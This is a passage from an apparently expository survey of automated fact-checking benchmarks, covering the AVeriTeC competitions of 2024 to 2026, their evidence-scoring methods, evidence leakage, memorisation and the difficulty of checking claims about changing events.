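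The number of answers matters too. A reference answer without a partner counts as 0, so a system that returned only one answer, with a match of 0.7, would average 0.23 across three reference answers and fail. Extra answers don't lower the score, although the program ignores any after the tenth, so most of the leading teams in 2024 submitted nine or ten per claim. The organisers raised their own baseline's evidence score by 2 points and its final score by half a point just by adding two copies of every question to its output.

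### Results in 2024

Eighteen of the 21 teams that entered beat the baseline. InFact won with a score of 63%, compared with 11% for the baseline. Scores are much less even when broken down by the correct verdict.

| System | All claims | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting/cherry-picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFact | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| HUMANE | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
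| CTU | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Dunamu-ml | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Baseline | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Average of all entries | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Weighted by how common each label is, refuted claims supplied about 47 of InFact's 63 points, and the two rare labels together supplied about 2. A team could therefore ignore both rare labels and lose few points, so the competition gave teams little reason to build a cautious system. Dunamu-ml did far better than the other leaders on "not enough evidence", but it had the lowest score of the four on refuted claims, which are about seven times as common as claims with that label.

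InFact may have recognised more than 12% of the "not enough evidence" claims, because its score of 0.12 excludes correct verdicts that failed the evidence test. A separate exercise gives a better idea of how systems handle insufficient evidence. Members of 13 teams read samples of evidence that other systems had retrieved and chose a verdict for each. They judged the evidence insufficient in 68 samples. The systems had agreed in 22% of these, but had answered "refuted" in 60% and "supported" in 12%. When the organisers repeated the exercise in 2025, the raters found 37 such samples, and the systems had answered "refuted" in 41% and "supported" in 30%. In both years, systems gave a definite verdict about seven times in ten when a human reader thought the evidence did not justify one. The samples are small and the raters were competitors, but the results from the two years are close.

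### The evidence score and human judgement

The same raters also graded evidence from 1 to 5 for qualities such as relevance and coverage (how much of the reference evidence it contained). Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared 278 of these ratings with the automatic scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.005 for coverage and 0.008 for relevance. The highest, 0.117, was for how repetitive the evidence was.

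One cause is that METEOR gives high scores to similar wording even when the facts differ. In one sample, the retrieved evidence contradicted the reference by giving different numbers, yet it scored highly because the sentences looked alike. Raters gave another set of evidence full marks in every category, but it scored poorly on METEOR because its answers differed from the annotators' in length and phrasing. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of comparing alcohol consumption in South Africa with that in other countries. A system could reasonably report that the country ranked ninth of 53 in Africa or that its people drink 7.1 litres each on average, but the two answers share few words.

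For any single claim, then, passing the 0.25 threshold was almost no indication that its evidence was good. The ranking of teams was more reliable, since the top-ranked teams also tended to do well with the human raters. Errors on individual claims partly cancel out across two thousand claims, and the final score also depends on the verdicts, which METEOR does not affect.

### Using an LLM as the judge

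For 2025 the organisers replaced METEOR with Ev2R, a method that Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos had proposed the year before. An LLM splits the reference evidence into single facts and decides whether the retrieved evidence supports each one. The evidence score is the recall:

recall = reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports ÷ all reference facts

Ev2R can also calculate precision, the share of retrieved facts that the reference evidence supports. The organisers left precision out to avoid penalising systems for useful background that the annotators had not recorded. A verdict counts only if recall is above 0.5, a threshold the organisers set using 100 claims that two sets of annotators had worked on.

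Suppose the judge splits the evidence on Griffith's claim into four facts: the 2007 total, the 2017 total, three years of decline, and the rise in 2018. A system that finds only the two totals has a recall of 0.5 and fails. If it also finds the years of decline, its recall is 0.75 and it passes, even though it missed the 2018 rise, which is the fact that makes the claim misleading. Ev2R handles differences in wording much better than METEOR, but it also gives every fact the same weight.

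Its scores are clearly closer to people's. In 2025 their correlation with human ratings was 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance, which is still low enough to allow many errors on individual claims.

The change of method transformed the ranking. Ullrich and Drchal print both scores for most of the 2025 entries:

| System | Old score (METEOR) | New score (Ev2R) |
|---|---|---|
| CTU | 0.41 | 0.33 |
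| HUMANE | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| FZIGOT | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| EFC | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Checkmate | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 |

CTU won on the new score but would have come fourth of these six teams on the old one. The organisers' baseline, a slimmed-down version of HerO, had the highest old score but tied for last on the new one. Yellow Flash was the only system whose score went up. Its developers used retrieved passages directly as answers, and these may have looked little like the annotators' short replies. But Checkmate and EFC did the same and their scores fell, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

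### The 2025 results and their limits

The 2025 rules were much tighter than those of the year before. Systems had to use open models, run on a single graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory, and average no more than one minute per claim. They could not call outside services, including search engines. The organisers ran all the entries, so the teams never handled the test claims. Seven systems worked, and the fastest, EFC, took 7 seconds per claim.

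A system could finish one stage for all 1,000 test claims before starting the next. Akhtar and colleagues admit this is artificial, because a real user would have to wait for the whole batch.

CTU won with a score of 0.33, but its results again varied widely by type of claim. It scored 0.40 on refuted claims, 0.18 on supported ones, 0.10 on "not enough evidence" and 0.06 on conflicting evidence. No other system did better on either of the last two labels, which are rare, and four of the seven scored zero on both. CTU also scored only 0.17 on claims about numbers, against 0.40 on claims about events or properties. The gap for numbers had been far smaller in 2024. Akhtar and colleagues think the new scoring method probably contributed to the change, which is plausible because the older method, METEOR, gives high scores to sentences with the wrong figure.

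### Claims with images in 2026

The 2026 competition used AVerImaTeC, a dataset of 1,297 claims that combine text and images. Cao and colleagues kept Ev2R and extended it to images. If a piece of reference evidence includes an image, the judge also rates how closely the system's image resembles it, from 0 to 10, and a score below 8 fails. The threshold for the evidence as a whole was 0.3, lower than in 2025, and teams could again use commercial models.

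HUMANE won with 0.5455 and a team called ADA-AGGR came second with 0.5369, a difference of three claims out of 352. CTU was third with 0.3466, and the baseline scored 0.1136. The two leading systems used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and CTU used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. All three models date from 2025, so these results may understate what newer ones can do.

The correct label was "not enough evidence" for only 21 of the test claims. HUMANE scored on none of these, ADA-AGGR on one, CTU on three, and the baseline, which came last overall, on four. These numbers are too small to rank the systems, but a team can clearly win without scoring on this label. The training data gave little help, since only about 18 of its 793 claims had this label and more than 95% were refuted. Cao and colleagues also see a deeper problem in that current models reason poorly when their sources conflict.

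The judge was less reliable with images than with text. Its coverage ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. For evidence from HUMANE, the winner, the judge's correlation with human ratings was only 0.06. HUMANE had submitted only text. The judge checked for images where the reference included them, but the human raters often thought the text was enough, so HUMANE's evidence may have deserved a higher score.

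REVEAL, the fifth-placed system, has a joint score of 23.6%, although an abstract in *Proceedings of the Ninth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop (FEVER)* (2026) calls this figure "verdict accuracy". A program that called every claim refuted without giving evidence would get 78% of the verdicts right, but its joint score would be zero.

### Why the winning scores do not form a trend

The winners scored 63% in 2024, 33% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Nearly everything besides the systems also changed between those years, so the scores don't show whether fact-checking systems got worse or better.

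| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test claims | about 2,200, text | 1,000, text | 352, text and images |
| Evidence measure | METEOR | Ev2R | Ev2R with images |
| Threshold | 0.25 | above 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Models | any | open, on one card | any |
| Winning score | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Winner on "not enough evidence" | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Baseline score | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The lead over the baseline does not measure progress either, because the baseline changed each year. In 2024 it was a chain of small models, in 2025 it was based on the previous year's runner-up, and in 2026 it used Gemini 2.0 Flash.

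CTU's results help to separate the causes, because the team entered much the same design in 2024 and 2025. It scored 0.50 in 2024 with GPT-4o. In 2025, with a small open model and new claims, it scored 0.41 by the old method and 0.33 by the new one, so about half of the fall came from the change in scoring. The rest could be due to the smaller model or to harder claims. The smaller model may not be to blame, because the score by the new method fell to 0.27 when the organisers put GPT-4o into CTU's 2025 system, although nobody had adapted the prompts to it. Systems do badly on numerical claims, which made up 39% of the 2025 test set, compared with 24% of the claims added in 2024.

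Each year's winner scored low on "not enough evidence", at 0.12 or less in all three years, despite the different rules and newer models. Poor retrieval may explain part of this, since the organisers count a claim only when the evidence also passes, but the human ratings from 2024 and 2025 suggest that wrong verdicts explain a large part.

### Numbers and dates at CheckThat! 2026

The CheckThat! Lab runs a separate competition for numerical claims. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) defines these as claims that require a checker to validate a quantity or a detail about time, whether stated or implied. The detail about time is part of what the claim is about, such as a date or a period. The task does not test whether a system notices that an answer has changed since last week.

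In 2025 teams had to predict whether a claim was true, false or conflicting. Heil and Pramov (2025), in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, tried giving an encoder model more evidence and splitting numbers into tokens differently. Neither helped, and they concluded that the quality of the evidence was the main obstacle. Their macro F1 of 0.57 put them among the top four teams.

In the 2026 task, which Struß and colleagues describe, teams instead train a model to rank reasoning traces, which are step-by-step arguments that each end in a verdict. The organisers supply the traces and evidence for each claim. For the training claims, GPT-4o mini wrote 20 traces per claim, with settings that made them vary. The top-ranked traces determine the team's verdict. The idea is that an LLM that often makes mistakes may still be right in some of its attempts, and a good ranking model could pick those out. The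 data consist of 8,000 claims in English, 3,260 in Arabic and 2,808 in Spanish.

Half of the final result is macro F1 on the verdicts, and half is Recall@5, the share of useful traces that the model ranks in its top five. Recall@5 understates how well the model ranks traces. If 15 of the 20 traces are useful, even a perfect ranking can fit only 5 of the 15 into the top five, for a recall of 33%. A trace counts as useful if it leads to the correct verdict, so Recall@5 can reward a poor argument that happens to reach it.

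An example on the CheckThat! Lab's official *Task 2* page illustrates a related problem. The correct label for the claim is "conflicting", but nine of the 15 listed verdicts are "false". In several of the traces, the model finds that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, and in one it then classes the claim as false because nothing corroborates it. The task has no label for "not enough evidence", so a model cannot give that as its verdict.

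In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, Sinha and Shrestha of Georgia Tech tested an LLM and a much simpler model based on word counts and matching numbers. Both reached a macro F1 of 0.59 in English. The simpler model scored 0.88 on false claims, 0.70 on true ones and 0.18 on conflicting ones, while the LLM scored only 0.13 on conflicting claims. Their best macro F1 in Arabic was 0.85, but the Arabic test set contained no conflicting claims. Without that label, the simpler model averages 0.79 in English, so most of the apparent gap between the languages comes from the conflicting claims.

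Systems do better at another CheckThat! task, finding the scientific paper that a social media post mentions without linking to it. A post might say only that a Stanford study shows vaccines don't work. Systems are scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right paper comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/5. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes the system that won among 37 teams, with an average score of 0.76 over English, French and German. Each post has one correct paper in a fixed collection, so a system never has to decide whether the answer exists.

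### A newer benchmark

*TRILOGUE* (September 2026) covers spoken dialogue rather than written claims, in English, Russian and Kazakh. It scores each stage separately, so that a poor verdict doesn't obscure good retrieval, or the other way round. On one verdict measure, the F1 score on false claims, an encoder model called XLM-R scored 0.62 over the three languages together when given only the claim, and 0.83 when also given the reference evidence.

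Evidence helped most in Kazakh, where it raised the score from 0.37 to 0.72. However, the Kazakh score without evidence varied by about 0.32 between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. In English, as on ClimateCheck, the claim alone gave a fairly high score. Evidence raised the English score from 0.71 to 0.88.

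## What makes benchmark scores too high?

Benchmarks consist of old claims that somebody has already checked. Researchers need the known answers to score a system, but those answers can also help the system, and a new claim has no known answer to help it.

### Claims written for the test

FEVER's crowd workers could make a false claim, such as "Telemundo is an English-language television network", by altering a sentence from Wikipedia. A claim made this way is easy to refute because Wikipedia already contains the correct information. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) surveyed 16 datasets and found that six contained no misinformation that had actually circulated. The false claims in those six were altered versions of true ones, or came from a game or from reworded user questions.

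FEVER's claims also tend to be about settled facts that probably appear many times in LLMs' training data. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Tian and colleagues in which web search improved an LLM's verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER claims.

The usual remedy is to take claims from fact-checking organisations, as AVeriTeC does. But journalists mostly choose claims they suspect are false. Glockner and his co-authors collected 20,274 PolitiFact verdicts from 2007 to 2021 and found that fewer than 10% of the claims checked in 2021 were true or mostly true. A system can do well on such claims by favouring a verdict of false, so its score is weak evidence of how often it would reject true statements in ordinary news.

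### Why counter-evidence is often missing

Glockner and his co-authors also argue that most research systems depend on evidence that does not exist when a false claim first spreads. One of their examples is a claim that producing the COVID-19 vaccine could kill half a million sharks. News organisations would probably have reported this if it were true, but since it was false, nobody had written an article explaining that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it rested on a false premise, that the vaccines used squalene, a substance obtained from sharks.

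To find out how common this is, the researchers read the fact-checks of 100 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that depended on things like pictures or scam websites, and sorted the other 75 by the main method the fact-checkers used to refute them.

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the reasoning or source behind it did not support it | 35 |
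| Found evidence that contradicted the claim itself | 20 |
| Traced it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied on experts' statements | 1 |

Fact-checkers refuted only 20 of the 75 claims (27%) in the way that most systems attempt. For 49 of the 75, they had to know where the claim came from. For example, one false claim described a protest in Holland as opposing COVID-19 measures, when it was about gas extraction. A news report on the gas protest refutes the claim only if the checker knows that both describe the same event, which is not clear from the claim's wording.

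The sample is small, and the researchers sometimes had to choose between several methods used in the same fact-check. Systems have also improved since 2022, and those with reverse image search can now trace some claims to their source. Even so, a new false claim will often have no published evidence against it.

### Evidence leakage

Once fact-checkers publish an article about a claim, the counter-evidence that was missing exists, and anyone who later searches for the claim is likely to find it. Evidence leakage occurs when a system is given evidence that would not have existed when the claim was made.

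Glockner and his co-authors measured how often evidence was leaked in MultiFC, whose creators had gathered evidence with Google. They used software to search for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for telltale words such as "hoax", and it flagged 11,267 of 16,244 false or misleading claims, or about 69%. They then checked samples by hand and found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged ones, which suggests that the true share was about 77%.

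The leaks had a large effect on scores. The researchers trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's six verdicts from the claim and the search results. It was right for 59% of the claims with detected leaks and for only 26% of the others. Leaving the claim out of the input lowered its overall accuracy by less than one point, so the search results alone were almost enough to match its original score. Claims with leaks might have been easier, so the researchers also tested the model on the same claims twice, once with only the leaked evidence and once with only the rest. On PolitiFact's claims, the leaked evidence nearly doubled almost every measure. On claims from Snopes, the gap was smaller, with 69% accuracy on leaked evidence and 57% on the rest, and macro F1 was slightly lower with leaks because the model predicted "false" too often.

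Ten of the 16 datasets in the survey contained real misinformation, and none of them had evidence that was both free of leaks and sufficient to justify the verdict.

Removing the original fact-check does not solve the problem. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) points out that several organisations may check the same claim and that other websites repeat their verdicts. In MultiFC, for instance, a Pinterest page revealed the verdict on a claim that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his entire estate to an LGBT group. A stricter approach is to limit the dates of the evidence as well. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) did this for QuanTemp++, a dataset of numerical claims, by blocking more than 150 fact-checking domains and asking the search engine only for pages older than the claim.

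In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tested how well such precautions work. AVeriTeC's annotators were supposed to use only evidence available before the claim. Lu and Setiawan checked the web pages behind 5,565 of the annotators' answers and found reliable publication dates for 2,232. In 419 of these cases (19%), the page was newer than the claim. An LLM got 84.4% of its verdicts right with all the evidence and 78.2% with only evidence that demonstrably predated the claim. Lu and Setiawan attribute 3.1 percentage points of this difference to hindsight. Much of the rest is probably due to the LLM having less evidence, since the stricter test also excluded many pages without a usable date. In QuanTemp++, only 4% of the evidence was too new, and the effect on accuracy was negligible.

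Nobody checked a sample of the recovered dates by hand, so these figures are approximate. They still suggest that leakage adds a few points to scores on a carefully built benchmark, compared with tens of points on MultiFC.

### Two faults in AVeriTeC's knowledge store

The 2024 competition had another leak. The organisers meant to exclude pages newer than the claim, but a date-format error let some into the knowledge store for the 1,215 newest test claims. These pages included professional fact-checks of the claims that systems were supposed to check themselves.

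Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared scores on these claims with those on the 1,000 older claims, which the error had not affected. The average score was 0.30 on the newer claims and 0.27 on the older ones. The organisers doubt that the error gave any group of teams a major advantage, partly because one team that ran its own Google searches also did better on the newer claims.

Their own figures are less conclusive. On average, the 12 teams listed as using the store scored about 5 points higher on the newer claims than on the older ones, and CTU scored 10 points higher. The three teams that searched Google themselves scored slightly lower on average. Three teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and the newer claims differ in other ways, such as more of them being labelled "not enough evidence". If leaks caused the whole 5-point difference, they raised those teams' overall scores by about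 3 points. The organisers have since released a corrected store with the right date limits and without the fact-checks.

The organisers introduced the other fault deliberately. To make sure that the store contained good evidence, they searched for the annotators' questions and answers, both word for word and rephrased, and then added the annotators' own documents. Nobody could do this for a new claim, because it requires knowing the answer. The task was still difficult, since systems had to find the evidence among hundreds of other documents. Papelo came fifth using only Google, so a system could do well without the store.

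Pavlíček and his co-authors measured how much easier fact-checking becomes when the evidence is very easy to find. They ran a 9-billion-parameter model twice on the same 293 claims from AVeriTeC, FEVER and a harder version of FEVER. The model first searched small collections built from the reference evidence, with about 50 passages for each of the two FEVER datasets. It then searched about 20 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, all the web pages archived for the claim. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate search methods did not recover the loss. Usmanova and colleagues found a similar difference, gaining 14 to 22 points when they replaced retrieved evidence with evidence chosen by annotators. Both experiments used claims that somebody had already managed to check, so the drop could be larger for claims about which little has been published.

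Live search removes one cause of inflated scores, the guarantee that the evidence is available. But if the claim is old, the search can leak the answer again, because fact-checks of the claim are now online. The surest way to avoid both problems is to save the evidence while the claim is still new.

### Answers from memory

Contamination, the presence of test claims or their answers in a model's training data, can occur even when the evidence is perfectly dated. Web pages from 2024 used to train an LLM may include the fact-check of a claim from 2020, and the LLM can then return the right verdict whatever evidence it receives.

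Lu and Setiawan looked for signs of this in Qwen3 14B, the model that CTU used to win in 2025. They gave it 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, first with the original names and then with placeholders in their place. For the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19, the model put the probability of truth at 1.00 with the names and 0.00 without them. Across all the claims, recall on supported claims fell from 42% to 13%, while accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%. Accuracy fell so little because most of the claims are false, and without names the model rejected nearly everything.

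Removing names also removes information that a model might legitimately use, so a drop in score does not prove memorisation. But an older model, which could not have learned how the stories ended, scored higher without the names. LiveFact, a newer benchmark, tests for memorisation by swapping names instead of hiding them.

### Verdicts that do not depend on the evidence

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct test. A model received a claim and a set of sentences, then returned a verdict and cited the sentences that justified it. The researchers deleted the cited sentences (the "ablation" of the title) and asked again, doing this four times. A model that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" once that evidence is gone, so its accuracy against the original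 label should fall to about zero.

The researchers report how far accuracy fell in relative terms. Converted back into plain accuracy, their results on FEVER are:

| Model | All evidence | After one deletion | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard training on FEVER | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
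| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to abstain | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The model with standard training tied for the highest accuracy, at 96%, but deleting its evidence barely changed its verdicts. We can therefore infer almost nothing from that score about how well the model would use evidence on a subject its training data didn't cover.

The training may explain much of this. Deng and colleagues left out claims labelled "not enough information", so standard training gave the model no examples of when to abstain. To fix this, they trained the model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and the correct verdict, and once without the evidence and with "not enough information" as the answer. The last row of the table shows the result. The method also worked on three other datasets, including one about COVID-19, where accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. On Climate-FEVER,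 a set of climate claims from the web, accuracy fell from 84% to 75%. Some of the lost verdicts may have been correct but not justified by the evidence.

Keeping a verdict can also be correct, because the remaining sentences may still support it. FEVER's annotators recorded enough evidence to settle each claim, but not every relevant sentence. This probably explains only a small part of the 86%, since the model trained to abstain almost never gave a verdict based on the remaining sentences. The off-the-shelf models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and most changed their verdicts much more often than the model with standard training. Newer models may do better still.

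### Claims newer than the model

Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024) found in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* that claims made after a model's training cut-off are not necessarily a harder test, even though using only such claims should eliminate contamination. They asked several LLMs, without search, to rate the plausibility of thousands of Snopes and PolitiFact claims from 2015 to 2024. The main models' training data ended in late 2023.

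GPT-4o's results on Snopes claims looked like contamination. The model separated true from false almost perfectly for older claims but did worse on those near or after its knowledge cut-off. Adding Google results restored most of its performance. Search may have made up for missing knowledge, but the search results could also have contained the published fact-checks.

Benchmark scores can be too high even when the test claims were made after the models' training cut-off. On PolitiFact, performance kept rising on these later claims. The models could not have memorised them, so something else must have made them easier. Chen and his co-authors found that recent false claims were more sensational and needed less research to reject. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, showed the same trend. It did better when trained on claims from 2022 and tested on those from 2023 and 2024 than when trained on claims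 from 2015 and tested on those from 2016.

The researchers then built a harder test from 431 NBC News stories published in the first two weeks of March 2024. GPT-4o rewrote each one to include believable errors. A second copy of GPT-4o, with access to a news archive, explained what looked suspicious, and the first used the explanation to revise the story. One story was about Iran's first parliamentary election since the 2022 protests over hijab laws. The first rewrite moved the election to Saudi Arabia, and the second copy objected that Saudi Arabia does not elect a parliament. By the fifth round, the story was back in Iran but gave a false cause for the protests, and its plausibility rating had risen from 2.1 to 9.2 out of 10.

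The final set had 402 true and 402 false stories. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model rates a random true story above a random false one, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored 49% without search, 65% with the news archive and 86% with Google. People with access to Google judged 99% of a sample of 100 stories correctly. Without search, GPT-4o gave low ratings to some true stories, such as one about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign.

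This is good evidence that a model needs search to judge recent news, but the exact scores apply only to this test. The false stories were harder than most rumours because they were designed to fool GPT-4o. They were also easier in one way, because each contradicted a true report that had already appeared, while no such report contradicted the shark claim.

### When good evidence counts as wrong

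Some scores are too low because the annotators recorded only one way to prove or disprove a claim, when there are often several. A system that finds different but equally good evidence may get no credit, even if its verdict is right.

One AVeriTeC claim says that foreign journalists in China work in an open and free environment. The annotators' reference evidence is that the Communist Party's Propaganda Department sends the media a daily notice listing censored topics. One system instead found a survey in which nearly half of foreign correspondents reported interference, harassment and physical violence. A human rater gave the survey full marks, but its METEOR score was poor. The LLM judge that replaced METEOR also checks for the annotators' facts, so it could reject the survey too.

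Systems often seem to find relevant evidence that differs from the reference evidence. In the human ratings from 2024, 71% of the evidence samples got one of the top two marks for relevance, but 36% got one of the bottom two for coverage of the reference evidence. The knowledge store makes the problem worse, because the organisers built it around the annotators' questions and it may not contain the documents needed for a different line of argument. A fairer method would judge whether the evidence justifies the verdict, whether or not it matches the reference. People can do this, but it is slow and expensive.

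No study has measured how many points systems lose this way, so we don't know how much of the inflation the loss offsets. The loss affects only scores that require a match with the reference evidence, such as the AVeriTeC score. It doesn't offset inflation in plain accuracy, including the 96% in the ablation study.

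## Why are claims about changing events harder to check, and what helps?

In most benchmarks, each claim has one verdict that stays correct whenever a system checks it. During a war, an epidemic or an election count, the correct verdict can change within hours. Such claims are harder to check for several separate reasons, apart from the shifts in topics and wording that make trained models less accurate. Each problem has its own remedy, but a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, preferring recent pages helps a system check this morning's death toll but makes it less accurate on a claim about 1954.

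### A verdict needs a date

*Time-Aware Evidence Ranking for Fact-Checking* (Allein, Augenstein and Moens, 2020) contrasts "Smoking increases the risk of cancer", which is true whenever anyone checks it, with "Face masks are obligatory on public transport", which is true on some dates and false on others. A verdict on the second claim therefore means little without a date. We can write the verdict on a claim c checked at time t as a function v(c, t), whose value is the label justified by the evidence available at that time.

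Suppose that a river floods a town, and people start posting that "the flood has killed 40 people". (The flood and its numbers are invented.)

| Time t | What the authorities have reported | v(c, t) |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 3 | 12 bodies found, many people missing | Not enough evidence |
| Day 2 | 40 deaths | Supported |
| Day 10 | 63 deaths | Refuted |

At hour 3, the count of 12 does not contradict the claim, because it includes only the bodies found so far. A system that compared the two numbers and ignored the missing people would wrongly return "refuted". Each of the three verdicts in the table is right at its time, so a benchmark that stored only one would mark the other two as errors. Small changes in wording also matter. "At least 40 people" is supported on both day 2 and day 10, and stays supported unless the authorities lower their count.

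A verdict can change because the world has changed or because people have learned more about it. A rule about masks starts and ends on particular dates, so an old verdict on it remains correct for the date it was given. But most of the flood's 63 victims probably died in the first few hours, so the claim was already false on day 2, although all the evidence supported it.

The remedy is to store the date with the verdict and state the time in the claim, as in "By the end of day 2, the authorities had reported 40 deaths." This claim is still supported on day 10. PolitiFact's rule of judging a statement by what was known when the speaker made it has a similar effect. Dates are also essential for software that matches new claims to old fact-checks, because without them it could apply a verdict from day 2 to a post from day 10.

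However, the wording of a claim often leaves its date unclear. Allein and colleagues discuss a claim from March 2018 that Australians "now need to visit a doctor to obtain codeine". The word "now" implies that the rule was different before, so an older page would give the wrong answer even if it came from a reliable source. In another claim, an Australian senator said on television that Indigenous children "at the moment" were ten times more likely to be living out of home. A system would have to look up the date of the broadcast to know when "at the moment" was. A dated verdict also helps only readers who see the date, which a cropped screenshot may not show.

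### Claims about a period

Some claims cover a period, and the verdict can depend on which first and last years are chosen, as it did for Trump's claim about manufacturing jobs. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) is a benchmark of 304 such claims from 41 fact-checking organisations. Its evidence is 400 time series, such as a country's yearly emissions, from the statistics site Our World in Data.

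One of the claims, which Boris Johnson made in 2021, is about Britain's emissions and economic growth. Gemini 2.5 Pro used figures from 1990 to 2019, which support the claim. The annotators used figures from 1990 to 2020, following the original fact-check, which criticised Johnson for relying on outdated figures that left out the effect of the pandemic.

In the system that Strong and Vlachos tested, an LLM first picks the relevant series from their titles and descriptions, and then the countries and years it needs. The software loads only those figures, and the LLM gives a verdict with a justification. This narrowing is necessary because a series averages about 11,000 records. Without it, the series Gemini picked would have fitted into a million tokens for only 31% of the claims. Gemini got 63.6% of the verdicts right and GPT-5.2 got 62.9%. Both results are modest, since 54% of the benchmark's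 claims are refuted and a program that always answered "refuted" would score about the same percentage.

To score retrieval, Strong and Vlachos multiply the F1 score for choosing the right series by the overlap between the system's years and the annotators' years:

overlap = years in both periods ÷ years in either period

Gemini averaged only 28 out of 100 on the combined score, so it often had the wrong series, the wrong years or both. Even a high score would not guarantee a correct verdict. In Johnson's case, 1990 to 2019 covers 30 of the 31 years, an overlap of 0.97, but leaves out the one that matters. TSVer also uses only annual figures, so it does not test how well systems handle numbers that change every day.

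### When the deciding evidence does not exist yet

Three hours into the flood, better retrieval cannot help because nobody has finished counting. The system should abstain and check the claim again later. The same applies to many false rumours when they first spread.

The label "not enough evidence" is rather crude because it covers both claims that tomorrow's official count will settle and claims that nobody will ever settle, such as those about what two people said in private. During a changing event, a more useful record would also include what evidence is missing and when to check again.

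Checking again need not cost much. A system that checks the flood claim at hours 3, 6, 12 and so on, doubling the time at each step, would make eight checks in 16 days. At 13 cents each, DEFAME's cost with GPT-4o, that comes to about a dollar. But the last two checks are eight days apart, so a new count on day 9 would go unnoticed for a week. Checking every hour would solve this, but it would be expensive for a million claims. A corrected verdict also doesn't automatically reach the people who read the first one.

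Google already uses a form of abstention in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, quote the company as saying that it suppresses them on several kinds of topic, including "rapidly evolving" ones. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. That rate depends heavily on how a search is phrased (64.7% for questions, 9.5% for the rest), so its being low is not a measure of caution. Overviews were clearly rarer on politically sensitive topics. Google does not publish its criteria, so outsiders cannot tell when it starts or stops treating a topic as rapidly evolving. Withholding answers on a whole topic also goes further than necessary, since even at hour 3 a system could safely confirm which river had flooded.

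### Out-of-date pages in the search results

By day 10 the right evidence exists alongside all the earlier reports. An article from day 2 headlined "Flood kills 40" matches the claim almost word for word, and neither BM25 nor an embedding model uses its age in ranking.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much outdated pages harm language models' answers. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find facts that had changed, and used an LLM to turn these into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. The models then answered a sample of 10,000 questions using a search engine that held both old and new versions of the articles. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of not knowing scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −1.

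When the search returned an outdated passage alongside the current one, performance fell by at least 20%. When it returned only outdated passages, the models did worse than with no relevant passages, because they gave confident wrong answers where they otherwise tended to say they were unsure. The prompt included the current date, the date of every document and an instruction to prefer the latest information, so these are not enough to prevent the errors. The models were open ones from 2024 with up to 70 billion parameters, and newer models may well compare dates better.

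The simplest remedy is to filter evidence by date. To judge a claim as of time t, the system discards everything published after t, which prevents hindsight. It can also discard old pages. On day 10 of the flood, it might keep only pages from the last two days, but this would remove a page from day 4 that explained how the authorities were counting the missing.

A filter also needs reliable dates, and software can't find a date on many pages. Allein, Saelens and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Temporal Reasoning for Evidence-Based Fact-Checking*, found a publication date for only 67% of the evidence documents in MultiFC. Even when a page has a date, the facts in it can be older. For example, an article from day 10 may repeat the count from day 2 in a background paragraph.

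### Recency weighting

Instead of discarding old pages, a system can lower their scores. A simple rule is

score = similarity × exp(−0.1 × age in days)

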